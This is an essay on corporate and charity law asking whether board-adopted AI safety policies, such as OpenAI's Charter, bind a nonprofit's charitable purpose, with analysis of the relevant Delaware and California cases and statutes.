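# Whether board-adopted safety policies become binding terms of a nonprofit's charitable purpose

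## The legal rank of a nonprofit's purposes, bylaws, resolutions and policies

A nonprofit's charitable purpose is the public end that its assets and activities must legally serve. Founders state that purpose in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document they file with a state (called the articles of incorporation in California). A safety policy, which usually comes later, is an artificial intelligence developer's published plan for assessing and limiting the risks of its models. A responsible scaling policy, for example, requires stronger safeguards at higher levels of capability. Boards and managers write these policies and can usually change them. The question is whether a safety policy can still become part of a nonprofit's purpose, so that directors who ignore it commit the same kind of wrong as directors who spend a hospital's endowment on something unrelated to the hospital's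 purpose.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the main test case. Its founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, and that nonprofit still controls the business. In 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes some unusually specific promises. There are roughly three positions on the legal effect of such a document. The first is that only the filed purpose clause binds directors. The second is that policies and public promises help define what the purpose means. The third is that a policy is evidence of how careful and loyal directors would act, but is not a term of the purpose. Judging between these positions requires some basic law on what a charity is and which of its documents outrank others.

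### Charitable corporations, charitable trusts and the attorney general

In a charitable trust, a donor transfers property to trustees, who hold the legal title but may use the property only for the charitable purpose the donor chose. Trustees who want to depart from the donor's terms normally need a court's permission. A charitable corporation is a legal person that owns its own property and is run by a board of directors. Corporate law gives the board powers that trustees lack, including the power to amend the founding document. Courts also tend to judge directors by corporate-law standards, which leave more room for honest mistakes than the rules for trustees do.

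The two forms overlap, because a charitable corporation can hold a particular gift on trust. OpenAI's first bylaws allowed for this by letting the board take back a grant and spend the money elsewhere only "subject to any charitable trust imposed on such funds". In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations told California's attorney general that a charitable trust covered all of the nonprofit's assets, not just particular gifts. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) did not concede this. It argued that OpenAI had diverted nothing even if the premise were true, and noted that the parties to a lawsuit were still contesting whether Elon Musk's early donations had created an enforceable trust. Whether a trust exists matters because a board has far less freedom to alter the terms of a trust than those of a corporation.

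Directors of a charitable corporation owe it care and loyalty, as the directors of a business do, but because a charity has no shareholders, their loyalty is to its purpose. In the leading Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's supreme court held that because a charity has a limited purpose, "those who control it have a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and to protect its assets. An action that palpably threatens those goals is contrary to the certificate of incorporation and therefore *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's powers. Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, relied on that passage when it opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. Some courts and scholars describe a separate duty of obedience to the organisation's purpose.

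Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue when directors misuse its money. Its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue for themselves, so states give the job to the attorney general. In the extreme case of OpenAI, the beneficiaries Delaware's attorney general represents are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

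California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI opens with a recital that the office is responsible for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring compliance with trusts and articles of incorporation, and protecting charitable assets. The recital doesn't mention policies, but it isn't a definition, so the omission may not mean much. According to Not for Private Gain, the attorneys general can protect the mission only through the nonprofit's board, so they have little power over the business if the board has little.

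The Internal Revenue Service also supervises OpenAI, which is exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. That section requires a charity to pursue exempt purposes and forbids it to enrich insiders. The IRS can revoke the exemption of a charity that violates either condition.

### Who makes each document, and who can change it

When two of a corporation's documents conflict, the higher-ranking one prevails. The certificate of incorporation ranks highest, followed by the bylaws (the corporation's internal rules of governance), board resolutions, management policies, and public statements. OpenAI's early rules are public because California requires charities to register and attach their articles and bylaws. The voting requirements below come from the documents attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), except for the majority needed to amend the certificate,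 which comes from Delaware's General Corporation Law.

| Document | Who makes it | Who can change it | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The incorporator, who files it with the state | The board, by filing an amendment | A majority of all directors; OpenAI's bylaws add a vote of the members |
| Bylaws | The incorporator and the first directors | At OpenAI, only the members, who are the directors | A majority of those present, if more than half attend |
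| Board resolution | The directors | The same board or any later one | A majority of those present, if more than half attend; without a meeting, every director must consent in writing |
| Management policy | Executives and their staff, sometimes with the board's approval | Whoever issued it, or the board | None, unless the board has reserved the decision |
| Public statement | Anyone with authority to speak for the organisation | The same people | None |

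The gaps between the upper rows are narrower than they look. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors. On a full board, four made a quorum and three of those four could pass or repeal a resolution. The same three, acting as members, could amend the bylaws. An amendment to the certificate took four votes and a filing. (These figures illustrate the structure and probably don't describe the present one. OpenAI reported eight voting directors on its tax return for 2020, one more than the 2016 bylaws permitted, so the members have evidently changed the bylaws since.)

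OpenAI's bylaws conflict with its certificate of incorporation on membership. Under Article SEVENTH of the 2015 certificate, the corporation has no members, but the bylaws adopted a month later make every director a member. The higher-ranking certificate appears to control, though the conflict hardly matters in practice because the same people decide either way.

The certificate ranks first for reasons other than the number of votes, including that anyone can inspect it and that an act outside it exceeds the corporation's powers. Another reason is Article FIFTH, under which OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in the purpose clause. If a charity with this wording later amends its purpose, the dedication might follow the amended clause, or it might hold each donation to the purpose in force when the donor gave it. On the second reading, the board can redirect only future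 income, and an attorney general could hold the charity to the old purpose for everything else.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees the safety and security of its models, gets its authority from a board resolution adopted by unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024. The resolution gave the committee real power, including power to halt a release. But a later board could withdraw that power by another resolution, subject to whatever OpenAI has promised to others. The 2016 bylaws let the board protect a resolution from amendment by its own committees but provide no way to protect one from the board itself. The consent is unpublished, as Not for Private Gain (2026) pointed out in asking for its release, so outsiders know its terms second-hand, from documents such as the California memorandum and the Delaware attorney general's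 statement of no objection to the restructuring.

Policies are even less binding. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release, and promised in it to review the document at least once a year. According to Not for Private Gain, by September 2026 the framework had gone 17 months without an update and still did not reflect the company's new structure. But OpenAI could keep its promise by reviewing the framework without changing it, and outsiders have no obvious way to know whether a review took place.

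A nonprofit's public statements can differ from its certificate. OpenAI amended its certificate in April 2020 to give it a new purpose. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, which an officer signed in November 2021, the mission was still to "advance digital intelligence", a phrase from the company's early days. Fortune (2026) compared the wording across years and found a different mission on the 2021 return, to build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity. The mission in OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, does match the purpose in the certificate. Officers sign these returns under penalty of perjury, but nobody would argue that the 2020 return changed the purpose back.

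### Four questions to ask of any policy

People who call a policy "binding" may mean quite different things by it. It helps to put four questions to each document.

1. Who can change it? If a chief executive can edit a policy overnight, strict wording adds little.
2. Who can enforce it? A claimant needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim to court. For a breach of charitable purpose the attorney general has it. For a breach of a voluntary policy there may be nobody outside the organisation who does.
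3. What remedy follows a breach? A court can block a transaction that violates the purpose, order directors to restore assets, or remove them. Departing from a policy may cost a developer nothing except criticism.
4. Does it outlast the board that adopted it? A resolution lasts until a later board repeals it. A contract is different, since the other side has to agree to end it. OpenAI's memorandum with California, for instance, ends only if both parties consent in writing.

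A policy can be legally enforceable without being part of a nonprofit's charitable purpose. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, and with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI can rewrite the framework, but Not for Private Gain notes that breaking it while it is in force exposes the company to penalties under SB 53. The statute would impose the same penalties on a developer with no charitable purpose, so they are not evidence that the framework has become part of a charitable purpose.

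### OpenAI's purpose clauses beside the Charter

The purpose clause of OpenAI's 2015 certificate, Article THIRD, begins with standard tax language limiting the corporation exclusively to charitable or educational purposes within section 501(c)(3). The corporation's specific purpose is "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Under the clause, the resulting technology "will benefit the public", and OpenAI is to try to release technology as open source for everyone's benefit "when applicable". The clause also rules out private gain. It describes an organisation that funds research, and it doesn't mention safety or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

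OpenAI filed the amended certificate on 23 April 2020. Not for Private Gain quotes its new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the bar on "the private gain of any person" remains. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with California that this purpose, the Mission "as currently codified" in the certificate, would survive its restructuring. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, restated the mission and announced that the nonprofit was now called the OpenAI Foundation.

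Whatever OpenAI's founders had in mind, the certificate they filed doesn't contain this wording, though people on both sides of the 2025 negotiations wrote as if it dated from the founding. The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI as incorporated in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the founders adopted that mission. The phrase is in the Charter, which came out two years before the amendment. The Charter's definition of the mission was thus added to the purpose clause in almost the same words by a filed amendment, the only method whose validity nobody disputes.

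The promises that follow that sentence in the Charter are another matter.

| Promise in the Charter | Counterpart in the 2015 clause | Counterpart in the quoted words of the 2020 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | Technology "will benefit the public" | AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | None on concentration of power; harm only by implication | None on concentration of power; harm only by implication |
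| Treat humanity as the primary object of fiduciary duty, and minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders | Bar on private gain, which covers part of this | Bar on private gain, which covers part of this |
| Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and drive its adoption across the field | Funding of AI research, with no mention of safety | None |
| Stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first | None | None |
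| Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | None | None |
| Cooperate with other institutions and provide public goods such as published research | Open source "when applicable", which covers part of this | None |

The entry on safety research needs some caution because the Delaware Department of Justice summarizes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, which suggests that the full clause says more about safety than the quoted phrases do. Even so, a general reference to safe development would be much weaker than a promise to do particular research and share it with competitors.

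The promise to stop and assist would require OpenAI to give up the most. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to drop out of the race if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" nears AGI ahead of it, and to help that project instead. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, though a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Neither purpose clause contains a similar commitment. Not for Private Gain took the charitable purpose from the certificate and this commitment from the Charter alone when it set out the safeguards at stake in the restructuring.

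At most, the purpose implies a duty to do whatever best serves it at the time, not the particular trigger or response in OpenAI's 2018 promise. If the aim is for AGI to benefit everyone, and racing a careful rival would make that less likely, then perhaps directors ought to stop racing. The Charter supports this reading to some degree, since in it OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others reach the goal. But a board that honestly judged a rival to be careless, or thought its own lead was safer for the world, could keep competing without violating the purpose as filed.

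The Charter and the certificate differed on openness. The certificate's 2015 clause was still in force when OpenAI wrote in the Charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its traditional publishing. The words "when applicable" in the clause may allow for that. If they don't, the certificate outranked the Charter on this point until the 2020 amendment, and a board that relied on the Charter to justify secrecy was relying on the document with less legal authority.

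### Whether the board adopted the Charter

The OpenAI Charter is a page on the company's website, not a certificate of incorporation, which corporate lawyers often call a "charter". The California memorandum uses the word in the lawyers' sense in one paragraph, where "PBC Delaware charter" means the certificate of the new public benefit corporation (PBC), the for-profit company that now runs OpenAI's business. When OpenAI's lawyers cited the mission "as stated in the Nonprofit's Charter", their footnote led to the web page.

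The Charter's web page doesn't record a vote. OpenAI describes the Charter there as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the company, and doesn't name a body that approved it. In 2018 Sam Altman, then a director and now also chief executive, spoke of the time "when we wrote our charter", where "we" could mean the board, the management or the staff. OpenAI's lawyers cited no resolution in their 2025 letter, and the California memorandum contains none for the Charter either. Its absence from the memorandum suggests there may not have been one, because the memorandum gives the exact date of the board consent that granted the SSC its authorities. For the Charter, it gives only the web address and a promise that the PBC will publish the document.

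There is better evidence that OpenAI treated the Charter as authoritative. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that investors and employees would sign agreements putting the obligation to the Charter ahead of their financial stake. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) includes a notice to investors that ranks the mission and the principles of "the OpenAI Inc. Charter" above any obligation to make a profit. It would be odd for a company to give investors such terms if its directors had never endorsed the Charter, and a court might infer approval from that conduct. Still, none of these documents records the board formally adopting the Charter, so its adoption remains unproven.

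The lack of a known board vote adopting the Charter has a limited effect on its rank. If the directors did adopt it, it has the standing of a board resolution, and under the 2016 bylaws three directors at a meeting of four could have repealed it. If they didn't, it ranks with management's policies, and OpenAI's executives could have rewritten it without any vote.

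## The view that only the filed purpose clause binds

On the strictest view, it doesn't matter whether OpenAI's directors voted for the Charter, because even a unanimous board resolution can't add a term to a charitable purpose. Delaware law puts a corporation's purposes in its certificate of incorporation and sets a procedure for changing them, which an ordinary resolution doesn't follow. On this view, directors must also be free to change their methods as the facts change, which they couldn't do if every method they adopted became part of the purpose.

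### The statutory argument

The rules come from Delaware's *General Corporation Law*. OpenAI's nonprofit is a "nonstock" corporation under that law, meaning it has no shares, and the statute calls its board the "governing body".

| Section | Current rule |
|---|---|
| 102(a)(3) | The certificate must set out the "nature of the business or purposes to be conducted or promoted" |
| 104 | The "certificate of incorporation" consists of the original and any later filed instruments that amend or supplement it |
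| 109(b) | Bylaws may deal with the corporation's business, affairs and powers if they are "not inconsistent with law or with the certificate of incorporation" |
| 141(a) | The board manages the corporation's business and affairs, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise |
| 141(b) | A majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum can act for the board, unless the certificate or bylaws require more |
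| 242(a)(2) | A corporation may amend its certificate to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes |
| 242(b)(3) | In a nonstock corporation, the governing body adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, "a majority of all the members of the governing body" votes for it, and the corporation files it |

A new version of section 242 of the Delaware Code took effect on 1 August 2026. It adds text about votes on the number of authorised shares and leaves the rules for nonstock corporations unchanged.

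An ordinary resolution can pass with fewer votes than section 242 requires, because section 141 counts only the directors present, and it is not filed. Filing matters even if every director votes in favour, because an amendment takes effect on its filing date or on a later date it specifies, up to ninety days after filing. The officer who signs the amendment also affirms, under penalty of perjury, that it is the corporation's act. A policy that has been on a website since 2018 has not gone through any of these steps.

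OpenAI knew how to amend its purpose clause, since it added the Charter's mission in 2020. The quoted wording doesn't include the promise to stop and assist a safer rival, so a defender of the strict view would infer that the directors chose what to make permanent and left the rest as policy. The directors may instead have thought the rest followed from the mission, but a court that reads the filed text first would probably want evidence of that.

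A fair objection is that this view makes a great deal depend on paperwork, when much the same people vote on the policy and on the certificate. The best answer is that if a board could make "stop and assist" part of the purpose by adopting a policy, a later board could presumably narrow the purpose by adopting a worse one, without filing anything or telling the attorney general.

The strict view also has the awkward result that the members' vote on changes to OpenAI's purpose may never have been legally necessary. Section 242 allows a nonstock corporation's certificate to require members' approval of amendments, but OpenAI put that requirement only in its bylaws.

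### Oberly v. Kirby

The statute doesn't mention policies, so the strict view also depends on case law. Its best authority is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which arose from a fight over a family foundation. Fred M. Kirby set up the foundation in 1931 as a Delaware nonstock corporation with broad religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes. By the 1970s his grandson, also called Fred, was its only member, which let him elect the directors. In 1984 the younger Fred secretly made his wife and four children members. His three siblings, who sat on the board, learned of this in 1986 and passed a bylaw making the directors the only members. Fred's side responded by voting the siblings off the board.

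The court held the siblings' bylaw invalid because the certificate gave existing members the power to choose new ones, and a bylaw may not contradict the certificate. This supports the strict view only a little, because a safety policy usually adds detail to a clause about benefiting humanity and rarely contradicts it.

The siblings' other argument, which is more relevant here, relied on a 1966 letter in which their father, Allan Kirby Sr., hoped that members of the family would manage the foundation "down through the generations". He had been a member and director for decades and had left the foundation about a million shares, but the court still called the letter a "legally insignificant expression of his hopes for the future". If he had wanted to guarantee his descendants a place, he could have written it into the corporate documents. But the court found that Fred had violated the certificate,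 which required at least three members at all times, by serving alone for eleven years. The court thought a timely suit over this would have succeeded, although Fred had since filled the places.

Like Allan Kirby, a board that publishes a safety policy has the means to amend the certificate. The comparison is imperfect, because Kirby wrote his letter as an individual and it concerned who would run the foundation, not its purpose. OpenAI published its Charter and had investors and employees sign agreements that gave the Charter priority. Publication alone may not add much, however. Brody (2004) cites a federal appeals court case about donations to the March of Dimes, a health charity. Applying North Carolina law, the court refused to treat the charity's campaign publicity as a restriction on how it could spend the money.

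*Oberly* is also the main Delaware authority on whether trust law or corporate law governs a charity's directors. The attorney general challenged a 1985 share swap in which the foundation gave up 1,118,826 shares of Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for about two million shares of American Express. The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which virtually prohibits trustees from dealing with themselves. The court refused, reasoning that someone who creates a charitable corporation gives the money outright and accepts the "far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". It thought Kirby's choice of a corporation deserved respect. It required the directors' deal to be entirely fair to the foundation, and found that it was.

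The reasoning about legal form matters most to the strict view. OpenAI's founders also chose a corporation, which gave them flexibility, but not without limits. The Delaware Supreme Court added in a footnote that even directors with no personal interest in a transaction can't validly approve it if it clearly threatens the charitable purpose, although the attorney general would have to prove the threat.

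Even this case doesn't quite support the view that *only* the purpose clause counts. Quoting an earlier decision, the court looked to both the certificate and the bylaws to determine the extent of the directors' duties. It also accepted that Allan Kirby's letter might have helped resolve an ambiguity in the certificate, had there been one.

### Why directors need room to change their methods

The last step of the argument depends on distinguishing the end, which the certificate states, from the means, which the statute leaves to the board. *An Open Letter* (Not for Private Gain, 2025) quotes OpenAI presenting the Charter as a set of principles for carrying out its mission, which sounds like a description of means.

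The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation, Inc.* (1979) shows what can happen when a charity's leaders fix their methods in advance. Almost all of the Benwood Foundation's wealth was stock in three Coca-Cola bottling companies. Two of its trustees came from the companies and two from a local bank, so that each pair could watch the other. To preserve this balance, the trustees signed a series of agreements, starting in 1952, that named their successors. The 1972 version fixed the board at four, although the certificate allowed three to five. Then the foundation sold the bottling stock to The Coca-Cola Company. Three of the four trustees rescinded the agreement and later elected two new colleagues, bringing the board to five.

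The court upheld the election. It held that trustees had a duty to use their best judgment when a vacancy arose, and it would not enforce a promise to appoint a particular person years later regardless of the circumstances. It also rejected the argument that the founder's wish for a balanced board imposed a duty, because neither the certificate nor the bylaws contained such a duty. If balance had been a term of Benwood's purpose, the trustees would have had to keep protecting an asset that the foundation no longer owned.

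Safety policies can go out of date even faster, because they list tests and thresholds for particular kinds of models. But *Benwood* was about a contract among trustees that one of them refused to give up, whereas directors who can revise a policy whenever they like haven't given up their future discretion. The case is therefore a good reason to doubt that a policy binds forever, but a weaker reason to doubt that it binds while in force.

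Some of the Charter's promises have nothing to do with caution, which is a further problem for the view that the whole document becomes part of the purpose. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI quoted the Charter's statement that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". If adoption made the Charter part of the purpose, directors would have a legal duty to stay at the frontier, and an attorney general could in principle sue them for falling behind. People who want only the safety promises to bind need a reason other than board adoption to single them out.

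### The federal organizational test

Federal tax law also looks to the founding document. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an organisation that wants exemption under section 501(c)(3) must pass an operational test, which concerns what it does, and an organizational test, which concerns its "articles", the document that creates it. Under the organizational test, in Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1(b), the articles must limit the organisation to exempt purposes and must not expressly empower it to pursue other activities, except as an insubstantial part of its work.

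The organisational test is easy to pass. Under the regulation, as quoted in the Digital Media Law Project's *The Organizational Test*, the stated purposes may be "as broad as, or more specific than" those in the statute, and a statement that the organisation exists for charitable purposes is ordinarily enough. According to the IRS's *Organizational test*, a charity can meet the requirement by referring to section 501(c)(3) to limit its purposes. OpenAI's 2015 certificate did so in Articles THIRD and FOURTH.

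Adopting a safety policy wouldn't make defective articles pass the organizational test, nor would repealing one make valid articles fail it. This gives the strict view only weak support by analogy, because the regulation sets a minimum for tax exemption and leaves it to state law to decide what directors owe to their charity's particular purpose. A charity that ignored its own policies might also fail the operational test if it stopped serving an exempt purpose as a result.

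### Two letters about OpenAI's assets

On 6 December 2024, California deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI to ask about its restructuring plan, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth. In a passage quoted in The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, he cited clauses of the articles under which "OpenAI's assets are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". He asked for a reply by 8 January.

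Lamerdin's approach fits the strict view, since he based his questions on the filed document. But he was asking about property, and the dedication clause is the obvious place to start. Similar clauses are common because the organizational test also requires a charity to dedicate its assets permanently to exempt purposes. The letter is thus weak evidence of how the office would treat a broken safety promise. Lamerdin also referred to the office's responsibility for "assets held in charitable trust", so he wasn't relying on corporate law alone. Delaware's preference for corporate law may not settle the matter in California.

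In the May 2025 letter answering the petition, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". Their responses to specific legal objections concerned assets and purpose. They argued that the nonprofit had received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for what it transferred to the for-profit arm in 2019. They also argued that it had always been "organized and operated exclusively" for its charitable purpose, a phrase that tracks the two tax tests.

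The lawyers discussed safety in a different part of the letter, on how the restructuring would advance the mission. They cited OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, and its red-teaming, in which testers try to make models misbehave. They described these as commitments and achievements, but didn't claim that the law required them.

A company that thought its safety practices were voluntary would probably write this way. But so would lawyers answering a petition about assets, and these lawyers had no reason to volunteer additional duties. They never argued that the Charter lacked legal force, and they cited it for the mission, which would be odd if they believed that only the certificate counts. They also declined to discuss whether California or Delaware law applied.

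### The word "safely" on the tax return

OpenAI's tax returns are a useful test of the strict view because the mission statement in them changed in a way that many people found alarming. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, compared the returns in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He found that in 2022 the stated mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2023 version also contained "safely". The 2024 return, which Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, used the certificate's wording instead, without "safely" or the words about financial return.

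Fortune reported that OpenAI removed the word when it restructured, and that every earlier filing had contained it. The second claim looks too broad, since the 2020 return described the mission quite differently. OpenAI did remove the word from its tax return, but there is no sign that the certificate changed in the same way. Not for Private Gain quoted the certificate's purpose without that word in April 2025, months before Altman signed the return. Its *Update* (2026), from September of that year, still gives the mission in the same terms.

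OpenAI seems to have changed the tax return to match the certificate. (If the full 2020 clause does mention safety, the return is an even poorer guide to the purpose.) On the strict view, deleting "safely" from the return removed no duty, because the word had never created one. Ebrahim took the deletion as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. He may be right about the company's priorities, but they don't determine what its directors are legally bound to do.

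### The trouble with a very broad clause

The main difficulty with the strict view is that it gives a court little to apply. Suppose OpenAI's board scrapped its pre-release tests to launch a model before a rival. To win, an attorney general would have to show a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the goal of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The directors would reply that humanity benefits when a responsible developer builds AGI first, or when people get useful tools sooner. Under *Oberly*, courts don't second-guess the wisdom of a charity's facially valid decisions. The attorney general would probably lose unless the directors were enriching themselves or the danger was obvious.

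The Kirby foundation's purposes were also very broad, but the court was able to decide the case largely by looking at its finances. Under Fred's management, the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million and its annual grants from $200,000 to $8 million, and the court found no financial harm to the beneficiaries. A court can't judge in this way whether a model was safe enough to release, because OpenAI's nonprofit could grow richer every year while its products became more dangerous.

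Ebrahim makes a similar complaint about the restructured OpenAI. He argues that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety because neither's stated mission mentions it. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) partly addresses this. Its eighth paragraph records a provision in the new for-profit company's certificate that requires directors to consider only the Mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Those who hold the strict view should approve of putting this rule in a certificate rather than a policy. But the rule only excludes certain interests, and directors must otherwise still apply the same broadly worded mission.

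Defenders of the strict view can answer that Delaware lets founders write a purpose as wide or as narrow as they like, and that a wide one gives the directors discretion. A court that filled in the details from old policies would take that discretion away. If people want a more exact duty, a majority of the board can add one and file it. This argument is persuasive when directors are choosing between two reasonable safety measures, but much less so when they have abandoned safety measures altogether, because the directors who could adopt a stricter clause are the ones it would restrain. An attorney general can press them to amend the certificate but can't adopt the amendment for them.

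Delaware courts have also not always read a broad clause in isolation. Benwood's certificate limited it to activities that promote "the advancement or well-being of mankind", about as vague as OpenAI's mission. Its bylaws were more specific, mentioning schools, hospitals and poor people in the area of Chattanooga, Tennessee, and elsewhere in the country. The Delaware Court of Chancery drew on both documents to describe the foundation's charitable purposes. It did so in passing, in a case where nobody disputed the purpose, and bylaws outrank policies. Still, the description is hard to reconcile with the idea that a court must look only at the filed clause.

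How far a court can go beyond the clause depends partly on the state. Not for Private Gain explains that Delaware courts give a certificate its plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts will consider such evidence if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear, and some have inferred a charity's purpose partly from its conduct. The coalition argues that the plain text already favours the public and that the outside evidence merely confirms this.

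In Delaware, defenders of the strict view would argue that a broad phrase isn't necessarily ambiguous. "Benefits all of humanity" is arguably both broad and ambiguous. It could mean that everyone ends up better off, that the gains to humanity as a whole exceed the harms, or that no group is excluded from the gains. These readings allow directors to take very different risks with other people's lives. If a court found the phrase ambiguous, *Oberly* would let the court consult the kind of document that the case otherwise treats as legally insignificant, and the Charter would be an obvious candidate.

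## The view that safety policies and public promises fill out the purpose

If a court did use the Charter to interpret OpenAI's purpose clause, people who hold the second view would want it to give the Charter a lot of weight. Directors can't apply a phrase like "benefits all of humanity" without deciding what it requires and forbids, and OpenAI made many of those decisions in public while it was raising donations, hiring staff and claiming a tax exemption. On this view, it would be unfair to let a charity attract support by explaining its purpose in specific terms and then defend itself in court by relying on the vague wording of its purpose clause.

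For about two years, OpenAI publicly described its purpose in terms that its filed certificate did not yet include. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the Charter on 10 April 2018. Eight days later Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told Congress that the nonprofit's goal was to ensure that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity". The certificate was not updated to match until April 2020, but someone who gave money in 2019 could reasonably have thought the Charter described what the money was for.

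### Charitable trusts under California law

This view has a better legal basis in California than in Delaware, where *Oberly* favoured corporate law. California's supreme court stated the main rule in *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (Spence, 1953), a tax case about a Methodist home for the elderly. The county argued that the home didn't qualify for an exemption, partly because it could amend its articles and use its property for something else. The court disagreed, reasoning that a corporation with solely charitable purposes takes property in trust for the purposes it has declared, just as if the donor had written that restriction into the gift. The home could amend its articles, but only property it acquired afterwards would be free of the old trust.

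OpenAI's "irrevocably dedicated" clause does not settle whether old gifts follow an amended purpose. If a California court applied the *Pacific Home* rule to OpenAI, each gift would probably stay tied to the purpose in force when OpenAI received it. But in *Pacific Home*, Spence looked for the declared purposes in the articles and called how the home used its property "wholly immaterial". He was deciding only whether the home had the legal power to ever take the property out of charitable use, so his remark may not apply to a dispute over what a purpose means. Even so, *Pacific Home* is the leading statement of the doctrine, and it does not support the idea that conduct can add to the articles.

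Promises to donors mattered more in a later dispute over a home linked to American Gold Star Mothers, an association for women whose children had died in military service. In 1947 Eleanor Boyd, the association's president for most of the next five years, incorporated a foundation to run a home for needy members. Six months later she had the foundation's articles amended to remove the reference to members. She didn't tell the association, and its chapters kept raising money for what she called "your home". By 1953 the foundation had collected $73,577, only $2,170 before the amendment. The foundation argued that it owed the members no more than the $2,170 had bought, which it calculated as a bedroom of 187 square feet and shared use of some common space.

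Ashburn (1958), in *Brown v. Memorial Nat. Home Foundation*, upheld a finding that the foundation held all of the money in trust for the members. He wrote that courts "look first" to a charity's charter, and he held that the foundation couldn't escape its original articles by amending them. This reasoning doesn't fully explain the result, because on a literal reading of *Pacific Home*, gifts that arrived after the amendment should have followed the amended articles. Boyd's statements to the donors explain it better.

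The foundation had also bought a large housing project from the federal government, under a statute meant to help parents of people killed in the Second World War. Ashburn held that the circumstances of that grant narrowed the trust on the housing project to those parents. Something outside the articles therefore did narrow a charitable trust, but only for one property, and the restriction came from the terms on which the government had sold it.

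The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17510.8* requires a charity to use contributions for the "declared charitable purposes for which they are sought". This seems stricter than the North Carolina law in the March of Dimes case. A donor who gave to OpenAI because of the Charter could argue that the Charter declared the purpose of the gift. OpenAI could answer that a "purpose" is a cause, such as beneficial AI, and doesn't include every method the charity described. The section covers only charitable contributions, so it doesn't apply to the much larger sums OpenAI has raised from investors.

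### Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger

The most useful case for the second view is a 1977 California Court of Appeal decision about Queen of Angels Hospital, a nonprofit corporation that had run a Catholic hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million after that. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people. The attorney general objected that the corporation was abandoning its main purpose.

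In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the corporation's articles authorized it to operate a hospital and provide "medical and surgical treatment of every kind and character", to support "acts of Christian charity particularly among the sick and ailing", and to educate nurses and medical students. The corporation argued that these words easily covered clinics. Kaus agreed that it could run clinics as well as a hospital, but held that it couldn't replace the hospital with clinics. He pointed to the corporation's name, the absence of any reference to clinics, and a provision on hospital income that implied the hospital would continue. The corporation could keep the hospital open and retain its assets, or close it and give up the assets to the successors named in its articles.

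The court also considered evidence from outside the articles. The corporation had operated a hospital continuously for 44 years, and its existing clinic was inside the hospital building. It had told California's tax board that it was in the "business of running a hospital" and had made similar statements to the IRS and the county. It had also asked the public for money for the hospital. Kaus wrote that such acts "further bind" the corporation to its primary purpose.

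Supporters of the second view can rely heavily on the phrase "further bind", because if statements bind a charity, they do more than help a judge interpret its articles. But the phrase didn't affect the result. Kaus had already said that the articles alone compelled his conclusion, and the extra evidence pointed the same way, so he didn't use conduct to narrow the articles. He also didn't have to decide whether conduct could narrow them, because both sides accepted that a charity's practice helps to define it. His authority for the phrase was a page of the *Holt* decision where the court only summarised the plaintiffs' allegations.

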